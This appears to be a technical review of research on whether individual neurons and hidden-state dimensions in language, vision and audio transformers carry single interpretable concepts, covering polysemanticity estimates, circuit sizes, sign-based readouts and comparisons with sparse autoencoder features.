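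Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely through its negative pole. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Shone and Dunlap found it active in one prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't include "John".

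Which pole is positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of a neuron's up weights and its output vector swaps the poles without changing what the model computes. The neuron still has the same two functions.

### From unreadable neurons to one main job

Two 2023 studies found most individual neurons hard to interpret. Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on that study's rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

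Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures to show how much has changed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since 2023, so these numbers don't show how much more readable the neurons themselves have become.

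How mixed a neuron seems depends heavily on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call this an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata calls the process recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining polysemanticity. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts is similar, in that it responds to a V shape they share.

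These explanations are plausible, but an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two topics. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence than finding a link afterwards.

The estimate also depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata considers only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though his samples are relatively small. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

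A different way of counting suggests that neurons match single concepts much less neatly. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents list every plausible reason for a neuron's strongest activations, split the list into separate conditions, and group similar ones. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

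This method tends to find more concepts than Cammarata's because its first agent keeps every plausible cue, whereas Cammarata's counts related offshoots as part of the main function. One neuron in the *NeuronScope* study responded both to causes given by the context and to uses of prepositions. Liu and colleagues count these as two concepts, but a reader could argue that phrases such as "because of" connect them. Anyone studying the 90% figure would need to set the rules for merging concepts before looking at the neurons.

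Other researchers have been cautious about Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His estimate is compatible with readable neurons, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

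### Do the descriptions predict anything?

A description of a neuron is more convincing if someone can use it to predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. They then tested whether a model given only the description could do three tasks.

The easiest task was to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and accuracy was 95%. Random text is an easy comparison, as it was for probes. Also, if the neuron were strongly active in 3% of passages, and the description misclassified 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest, only about 37% of the passages it picked out would strongly activate the neuron.

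Tigges and colleagues next tested how well they could predict the neuron's activation at each token. They removed the neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then substituted the predicted activations for the real ones. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable increase in loss.

Finally, the model wrote new text designed to activate the neuron. Some of it activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the strongest evidence for the description, because text based on a description of the wrong property would be unlikely to have this effect.

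Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used it. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. But a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado", perhaps because the two words end alike, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. This part of the study uses random directions as baselines, a control that the sign results for hidden-state dimensions lack.

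All these tests depend on the texts that researchers choose. An older study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shone and Dunlap cite, found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations matter most in unfamiliar situations, so researchers should test them on gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post has no measurements, but it usefully proposes that an explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

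### Small circuits for single behaviours

Even accurate descriptions would be of limited use if every behaviour involved most of a model's neurons. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for small circuits, sets of neurons that account for one behaviour. After an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". For four types of sentence like this, they did the following:

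1. They took 300 pairs of openings that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural.
2. They estimated how much each neuron's change in activation contributed to the change in preference between the two verbs, and ranked the neurons.
3. On 40 new pairs, they kept the top neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activations.
4. They also did the reverse, setting only the top neurons to their averages.

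Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains after the third step. Suppose the full model prefers "have" by 4 logits, and by 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. If a circuit on its own gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.94. If averaging only the circuit's neurons leaves 0.7, the remaining share is 0.06, so the neurons outside the circuit produce little of the preference on their own.

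About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and the circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. These results depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons. With Integrated Gradients, an older method, neurons did somewhat worse than SAE features. RelP, the method that eliminated this difference, treats the nonlinearities as fixed for each input, so the contributions add up exactly.

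They also found small sets of neurons for separate steps of a chain of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state before naming the state's capital. Changing these neurons changed the answer. Neither result shows that each neuron does only one thing, because a neuron that helps choose "have" could do many other things in other sentences.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Choosing between two verbs is much simpler than predicting the next token in any text. Tigges and colleagues tested next-token prediction with weak activations set to zero. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At each token they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.00, that increase would typically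 lower the probability the model gives the correct token by about 6%.

Along random axes, the MLP's values would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of them would make up only about 38% of the total squared size. Keeping only those 320 values at each token would therefore discard most of the MLP's activity. The rise of just 2.9% suggests that the neurons' own axes concentrate what matters much better than random axes would.

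A recount by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, makes the result look a little less striking. The layers also have a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we count its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

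The same study measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Among dense models, which send every token through the whole MLP, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
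|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Each neuron could still have one function, but someone who knew every neuron's function would have to follow hundreds of thousands of them to fully account for one prediction by a large model. The circuits of 200 neurons are much smaller because they explain only the preference for one verb over another.

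Mixtures of experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends there, and these may already be similar. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with ordinary clustering instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens. It's unclear whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

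Researchers also disagree about whether to describe a neuron by its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng argue in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

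Both could be right. In a million tokens, the top 3% is 30,000 activations, and a description based on the 20 most extreme could easily miss most of what the neuron does in the rest. Zeroing the weak activations raised the average loss only slightly, but the loss could still have risen more in a few kinds of text.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas much of the disagreement about polysemanticity concerns what activates it. They used the J-lens to find which tokens a neuron's output vector makes more likely, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

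The "John" neuron has one function by this standard but might have two by the older one, because password-cracking software has nothing to do with the Gospels. Which standard is better depends on the purpose. The newer one suits someone who wants to know why the model wrote "John", but someone monitoring the model for talk of hacking would learn very little from seeing this neuron active.

Neurons can still be useful for monitoring if they are chosen carefully. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

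A neuron's input and output can also point in opposite directions. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares the direction that activates each neuron with the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream. The toy neuron from the beginning, with input weights (1, −1, −1, 0), had an activation of 2.0, which was the weighted sum of the state. Adding the neuron's output to the state raised that sum to 3.8, so the neuron strengthened the pattern that had activated it. If its output vector had the opposite sign, the sum would fall to 0.2.

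Most real neurons seem to be of the second kind. In three models with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons weakened the pattern that activated them, compared with half before training. The model evidently learns which outputs to pair with which inputs. When Oh and colleagues swapped output vectors between neurons and continued training, the vectors changed to fit their new neurons. Most neurons also affected the prediction mainly through later neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix therefore describes only a few neurons well, mostly in the last layers.

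These experiments mostly studied an older type of neuron that has no gate. For SwiGLU neurons, the input weights alone may not show whether a neuron strengthens or weakens its pattern, because a closed gate reverses the effect of the up value.

### What carries over to hidden-state dimensions

Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that the good results for neurons don't carry over to hidden-state dimensions. They repeated the search for circuits using the MLP's outputs, the vectors that the MLP adds to the residual stream, which have the same axes as the hidden state. Circuits built from individual output dimensions had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. This makes sense because one neuron's output vector typically changes nearly all the dimensions, so its effect can look like thousands of small changes. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better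 because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

The number of active neurons makes the same problem worse. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons matter at each token, and they all write to a hidden state with only a few thousand dimensions. Even if every neuron had one function, a single dimension would mix the outputs of many neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, arguing that the residual stream needs it much more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if single hidden-state dimensions are mostly unreadable. Linsefors presents the view as a current belief, though, not as a measurement.

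However, when Nalagatla and colleagues applied the sign test behind Bag of Dims to MLP activations, the per-dimension scores were within 0.05 of those for the hidden state. By this measure, neurons are hardly easier to read than hidden-state dimensions.

But the test probably underrates neurons. It gives an activation of −0.03 the same weight as one of −5.7, although weak activations affect the model much less. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for every country name and close to zero for everything else, with a random sign. The neuron would score only 0.75, even though a threshold slightly above zero would separate the two groups perfectly. Similar sign scores therefore don't show that the hidden state's axes are as meaningful as the neurons.

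The most directly applicable finding is that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which Shone and Dunlap found by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. In the earlier version of the Bag of Dims paper, however, the dimensions that best identified a concept in one layer overlapped with those in another only about as much as chance would predict. Shone and Dunlap measured what a vector does to the output, whereas the Bag of Dims paper measured which signs go with a concept. Still, if a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer while the best dimensions keep changing, tracking the direction is a better way to follow a concept through a model.

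## Does the same encoding appear in vision and audio models?

The signs of hidden-state dimensions also carry information about images and sounds. The evidence for single dimensions is strong in the one audio model that Nalagatla and colleagues tested, but weaker in their two image models, where some scores are no better than chance. They didn't compare the stored axes with rotated ones in any of these models, so the results can't show that transformers in general store concepts in single dimensions.

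### The three models

An image transformer cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a CLS token, which gathers information about the whole picture. An audio transformer does much the same with a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time.

All three models have 12 layers, 768 dimensions and about 86 million parameters. ViT-Base learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. DINOv2-Base learned from 142 million unlabelled images through self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. AST, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, learned to label sounds in the AudioSet collection.

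For the image models, Nalagatla and colleagues used the CLS token's final state for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and looked at 12 superclasses (broad groups of classes), such as cats and vehicles. For AST, they used 2,000 clips from ESC-50, which has 40 clips of each of 50 sounds, and averaged the final state over all positions in a clip. The sign of an average can differ from the sign at most positions. For example, a dimension that is 3 at one position and −1 at two others has a positive average.

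### Which scores beat luck?

The per-dimension score works as it does for words, but the cutoff for counting a concept as detected was 0.70 instead of the 0.75 used for language. DINOv2 reached the cutoff for 9 of the 12 superclasses and ViT-Base for 11. With the language cutoff, the counts would have been 3 for DINOv2 and 7 for ViT-Base.

Small groups, such as the 11 photographs of flowers, are a bigger problem. A dimension that is positive for half of all images has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the same sign for 11 random images. Among 768 such dimensions, at least one will do this about half of the time, for a score of 0.75. If the best dimension matches on only 10 of the 11, it scores 0.70. The last column of the table gives rough estimates of the best score that chance would typically produce, assuming the dimensions are independent and have fairly balanced signs.

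| Superclass | Images | DINOv2 | ViT-Base | Typical best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 11 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.74 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 0.73 |
| Cats | 13 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Fish | 16 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.70 |
| Primates | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.69 |
| Insects | 20 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.68 |
| Musical instruments | 20 | 0.721 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.65 |
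| Reptiles | 34 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 38 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 0.64 |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.62 |
| Dogs | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0.58 |

DINOv2's score for flowers is therefore no evidence that any dimension tracks flowers, although it counts as a detection. The furniture scores aren't convincing either. DINOv2's score of 0.666 for dogs counts as a failure, yet it is far above what chance would produce with 118 images. A fixed cutoff is too lenient for small groups of images and too strict for large ones.

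Nalagatla and colleagues also tested layer 11, one layer earlier, this time comparing the scores with those of random sets. In both image models, all 12 superclasses scored above 0.70 and above the 95th percentile of the random sets. Flowers may therefore be readable at layer 11 even though the final-layer score doesn't show it. They ran the same test on attention keys, the vectors that help determine which tokens a head attends to. All 12 superclasses scored above 0.70 in the keys of both models, but only 11 beat the random sets, which confirms that a score above 0.70 can occur by chance.

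The audio results are much stronger. With 40 clips per sound, the best score expected by chance is about 0.63, but all 50 sounds scored above 0.70 and 47 scored above 0.80. The highest scores were 0.970 for trains, 0.961 for thunderstorms and 0.942 for sea waves. A dimension would score 0.97 if it were positive for all 40 train clips and about 118 (6%) of the other 1,960 clips. About three-quarters of the positive clips would not be trains, but such a dimension would still be much closer to a detector for one concept than those in the language models.

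This doesn't mean that audio models in general have more readable dimensions. AST had learned to label sounds, and each ESC-50 sound had to stand out from only 49 others, whereas "country" had to stand out from a whole vocabulary.

It's also unclear whether the dimensions track the labelled concepts. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) searched a different audio transformer for neurons specific to each sound in two collections of clips. The neurons for "train" in one collection overlapped more with those for "wind" in the other than with those for "train", perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind noise. Similarly, the neurons for "cough" overlapped more with those for "dog" than with those for "cough". AST's best dimension for trains could also be tracking background noise, and scoring it on other collections of train recordings would help to find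 out.

### Reading many signs at once

Nalagatla and colleagues detected animals of any kind by counting sign agreements over 50 dimensions. The AUC was 0.977 for ViT-Base and 0.831 for DINOv2. If they chose and scored the dimensions on the same photographs, the DINOv2 result is weaker than it looks. About 40% of the photographs showed animals. If we labeled a random 40% "animal" instead and picked the 50 dimensions that fit best, each would fit only slightly, but together they would reach an AUC of about 0.76 on those photographs. ViT-Base's score is too high to be explained this way.

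A linear probe scored 0.931 on DINOv2. If the probe was also detecting animals, the 50 signs missed much of the information in the hidden state. A small neural network scored slightly higher, at 0.938, so combining dimensions nonlinearly may help a little in this model. The probe and the network tied at 0.978 on ViT-Base and at 1.000, the maximum score, on AST.

Another test used the signs of all 768 dimensions. It paired each photograph with the other photograph that had the most matching signs, then checked whether both or neither showed an animal. This was true for 93% of photographs with DINOv2 and 96% with ViT-Base, while always answering "not an animal" would be right 60.2% of the time. With AST, the nearest sound clip came from the same broad category, out of five, 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Some ESC-50 clips come from the same original recording, which makes this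 task easier.

These results show that similar images and sounds have similar sign patterns. Signs along randomly rotated axes also preserve similarity, so they might produce similar results.

### Steering a classifier

An image or audio classifier has a row of weights for each class, much as a language model has a row for each token. Nalagatla and colleagues used the same method as in their language experiments, pushing the hidden state towards the signs of a class's row over a band of layers.

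This test used 40 photographs with 16 target classes and 30 audio clips with 12. At full strength, the push always made the classifier choose the target class, although none of the inputs belonged to it. Shuffling the target's signs reduced the success rate to 0%. Pushing toward one class never made the classifier switch to a different one.

This is clear evidence that the method controls the classifier, but beating shuffled signs is an easy test. Suppose a class has the weights (0.5, −1.0, 0.2, −0.3). Adding its sign pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), to the hidden state raises that class's logit by 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.0. Adding the shuffled pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) changes it by 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.4. With 768 weights that follow a bell curve around zero, the correct pattern raises the logit about 22 times as much as a shuffled one typically changes it. In the real model, the added pattern's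 effect also passes through later layers, so this calculation doesn't fully describe it, but we should expect a large difference.

Rotated axes should give about the same difference here too. A better control would push the state towards the signs of the rotated row with the same overall strength. If that worked equally well, the success would not depend on the stored axes.

In AST, pushing in only the early, middle or late third of the band produced the target class at most 8% of the time. Nalagatla and colleagues take this to mean that the model builds a concept across many layers. But the push from a third of the band may just be too small, which they could test by tripling its strength.

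### What labels change

ViT-Base scored higher than DINOv2 on nine of the 12 superclasses and had more dimensions that passed the cutoff (107 against 30 for primates, for example). Nalagatla and colleagues describe the training objective as the only difference between the two models, and conclude that training with labels sharpens a structure already present without them.

But the models also learned from different images. The test photographs came from ImageNet, and the superclasses group the classes that ViT-Base had learned to tell apart, so it had an advantage that may have little to do with labels as such. The models can also differ in smaller ways, such as patch size. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied a ViT-Base with patches 16 pixels wide and a DINOv2-Base with patches 14 pixels wide. Training the same network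 on the same images with each objective would isolate the effect of labels.

In *AND*, Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) trained two copies of BEATs, an audio transformer that had learned without labels. They trained only a final classification layer in one copy and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled ESC-50 clips in the other. They counted a neuron as interpretable if descriptions of at least four of the clips that activated it most shared a theme. The share of uninterpretable neurons stayed about the same across the layers of the first copy, but fine-tuning lowered it in the deeper layers. This supports the idea that training with labels makes individual units more interpretable, at least for neurons.

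Kawamura and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared two audio transformers with the same architecture, one trained with labels and one without. They measured how often each neuron was positive for each sound, which is a kind of sign readout, and kept the neurons whose positive activations were concentrated on the fewest sounds. On ESC-50, the model trained without labels averaged 37.9 specific neurons per sound, compared with 24.7 for the model trained with labels.

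However, the higher number may not mean that its neurons are more specific. The procedure keeps the same share of neurons in both models, about 700 of 36,864, and one neuron can count for several sounds. With 50 sounds, the averages imply that each neuron counted for about 2.7 sounds in the model trained without labels and 1.8 in the other. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that neurons respond to more varied sounds after training without labels.

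Kawamura and colleagues also found that disabling 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions, while disabling random neurons had smaller, more scattered effects. But disabling 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz mainly improved accuracy on country and pop. A neuron can therefore respond to a class without being necessary for recognising that class.

### Learned features in image models

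Other recent work on image transformers favours learned directions over stored dimensions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activated the unit. In the residual stream, the best stored dimension scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.61, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had dimensions.

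This gap makes the dimensions look less interpretable than they are. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so only the images that activate it affect its score, whereas nearly every image affects a dimension's score. Suppose a dimension, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is 1 for ten images of parrots and 0.4 for 990 other images. A threshold would separate the parrots perfectly, but pairs of parrot images would make up only about 0.05% of the total weight, so the score would mostly reflect how similar the other images are to one another.

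Human ratings avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues asked people to judge visualisations of SAE features and of raw neurons, which appear to be the residual stream's dimensions. The raters didn't know which kind they were looking at. They found the features more interpretable in every layer, and 16 volunteers with no background in the field agreed.

Kim and colleagues also built circuits from each kind of unit and measured how much of the model's preference for a class the circuits preserved, averaged over circuit sizes.

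| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random raw neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Best raw neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Best SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The raw units do worst in the two models trained without class labels, which again suggests that training with labels aligns a model's representation more closely with its stored dimensions. But the raters mostly saw the images that activated a unit most strongly, so they judged one end of its range, whereas a sign readout uses both. Neither study included random directions, so neither shows whether the stored dimensions are better than arbitrary ones.

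The sign of a state's component along a learned direction can also be meaningful. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found pairs of features in DINO models that point in opposite directions, so each pair forms one axis with a different concept at each end. It also argues that concepts may be regions of the state space rather than directions. If so, one sign could show which side of a boundary a state is on, but several would be needed to enclose a region.

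Some units in image models are easy to describe but carry little information about the image. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a few dimensions in models with 7 billion parameters have very large values for all patches and images, much like the outlier dimensions in language models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found fewer than 25 neurons in a larger version of DINOv2 that were consistently active on patches with abnormally large hidden states, so these neurons detect a quirk of the model rather than an object.

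*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a study that labelled image-transformer neurons layer by layer and found edges and colours in early layers, then object parts and categories in later ones. Tests based on categories such as "furniture" could therefore miss early dimensions that clearly track a colour or the position of an edge.

### What would make the pattern general?

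Nalagatla and colleagues propose that when a transformer with a residual stream is trained by gradient descent, its dimensions specialise whatever the objective. They found similar results after next-token prediction, classification and self-distillation, and suggest that the shared architecture is the reason.

In their own tests, signs were also readable in Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-4-3B, which process text without standard attention. This suggests that the cause of readable sign patterns is something these models share with transformers, and there are several candidates. The tests compared whole sign patterns rather than single dimensions, so they don't show that either model has specialised dimensions.

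| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Similar networks with and without them | Stored axes beat rotated ones only in networks with residual connections |
| Adam's separate scaling of each weight | The same model trained with Adam and with OrthoAdam | Stored axes beat rotated ones only after training with Adam |
| The geometry of high-dimensional states | Stored and rotated axes of the same trained model | Both sets of axes do equally well |
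| Similarity already present in the inputs | Trained and untrained copies of the same model | The untrained copy also scores well |

A fair test of residual connections would use hidden states taken where no nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, since such a nonlinearity could by itself favour the stored axes, as it probably does in AlexNet. The optimiser comparison should use normalisation with one shared gain, so that the normalisation doesn't favour the stored axes either.

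Comparing a model with an untrained copy matters more for images and sounds than for text. Two recordings of rain are already similar as raw input, unlike the words "France" and "Spain", so a network with random weights would probably give them similar states. An untrained AST might separate rain from roosters quite well. Nalagatla and colleagues report concept scores for untrained models only in language. Without the same test on AST, we can't tell how much of its strong result comes from training.
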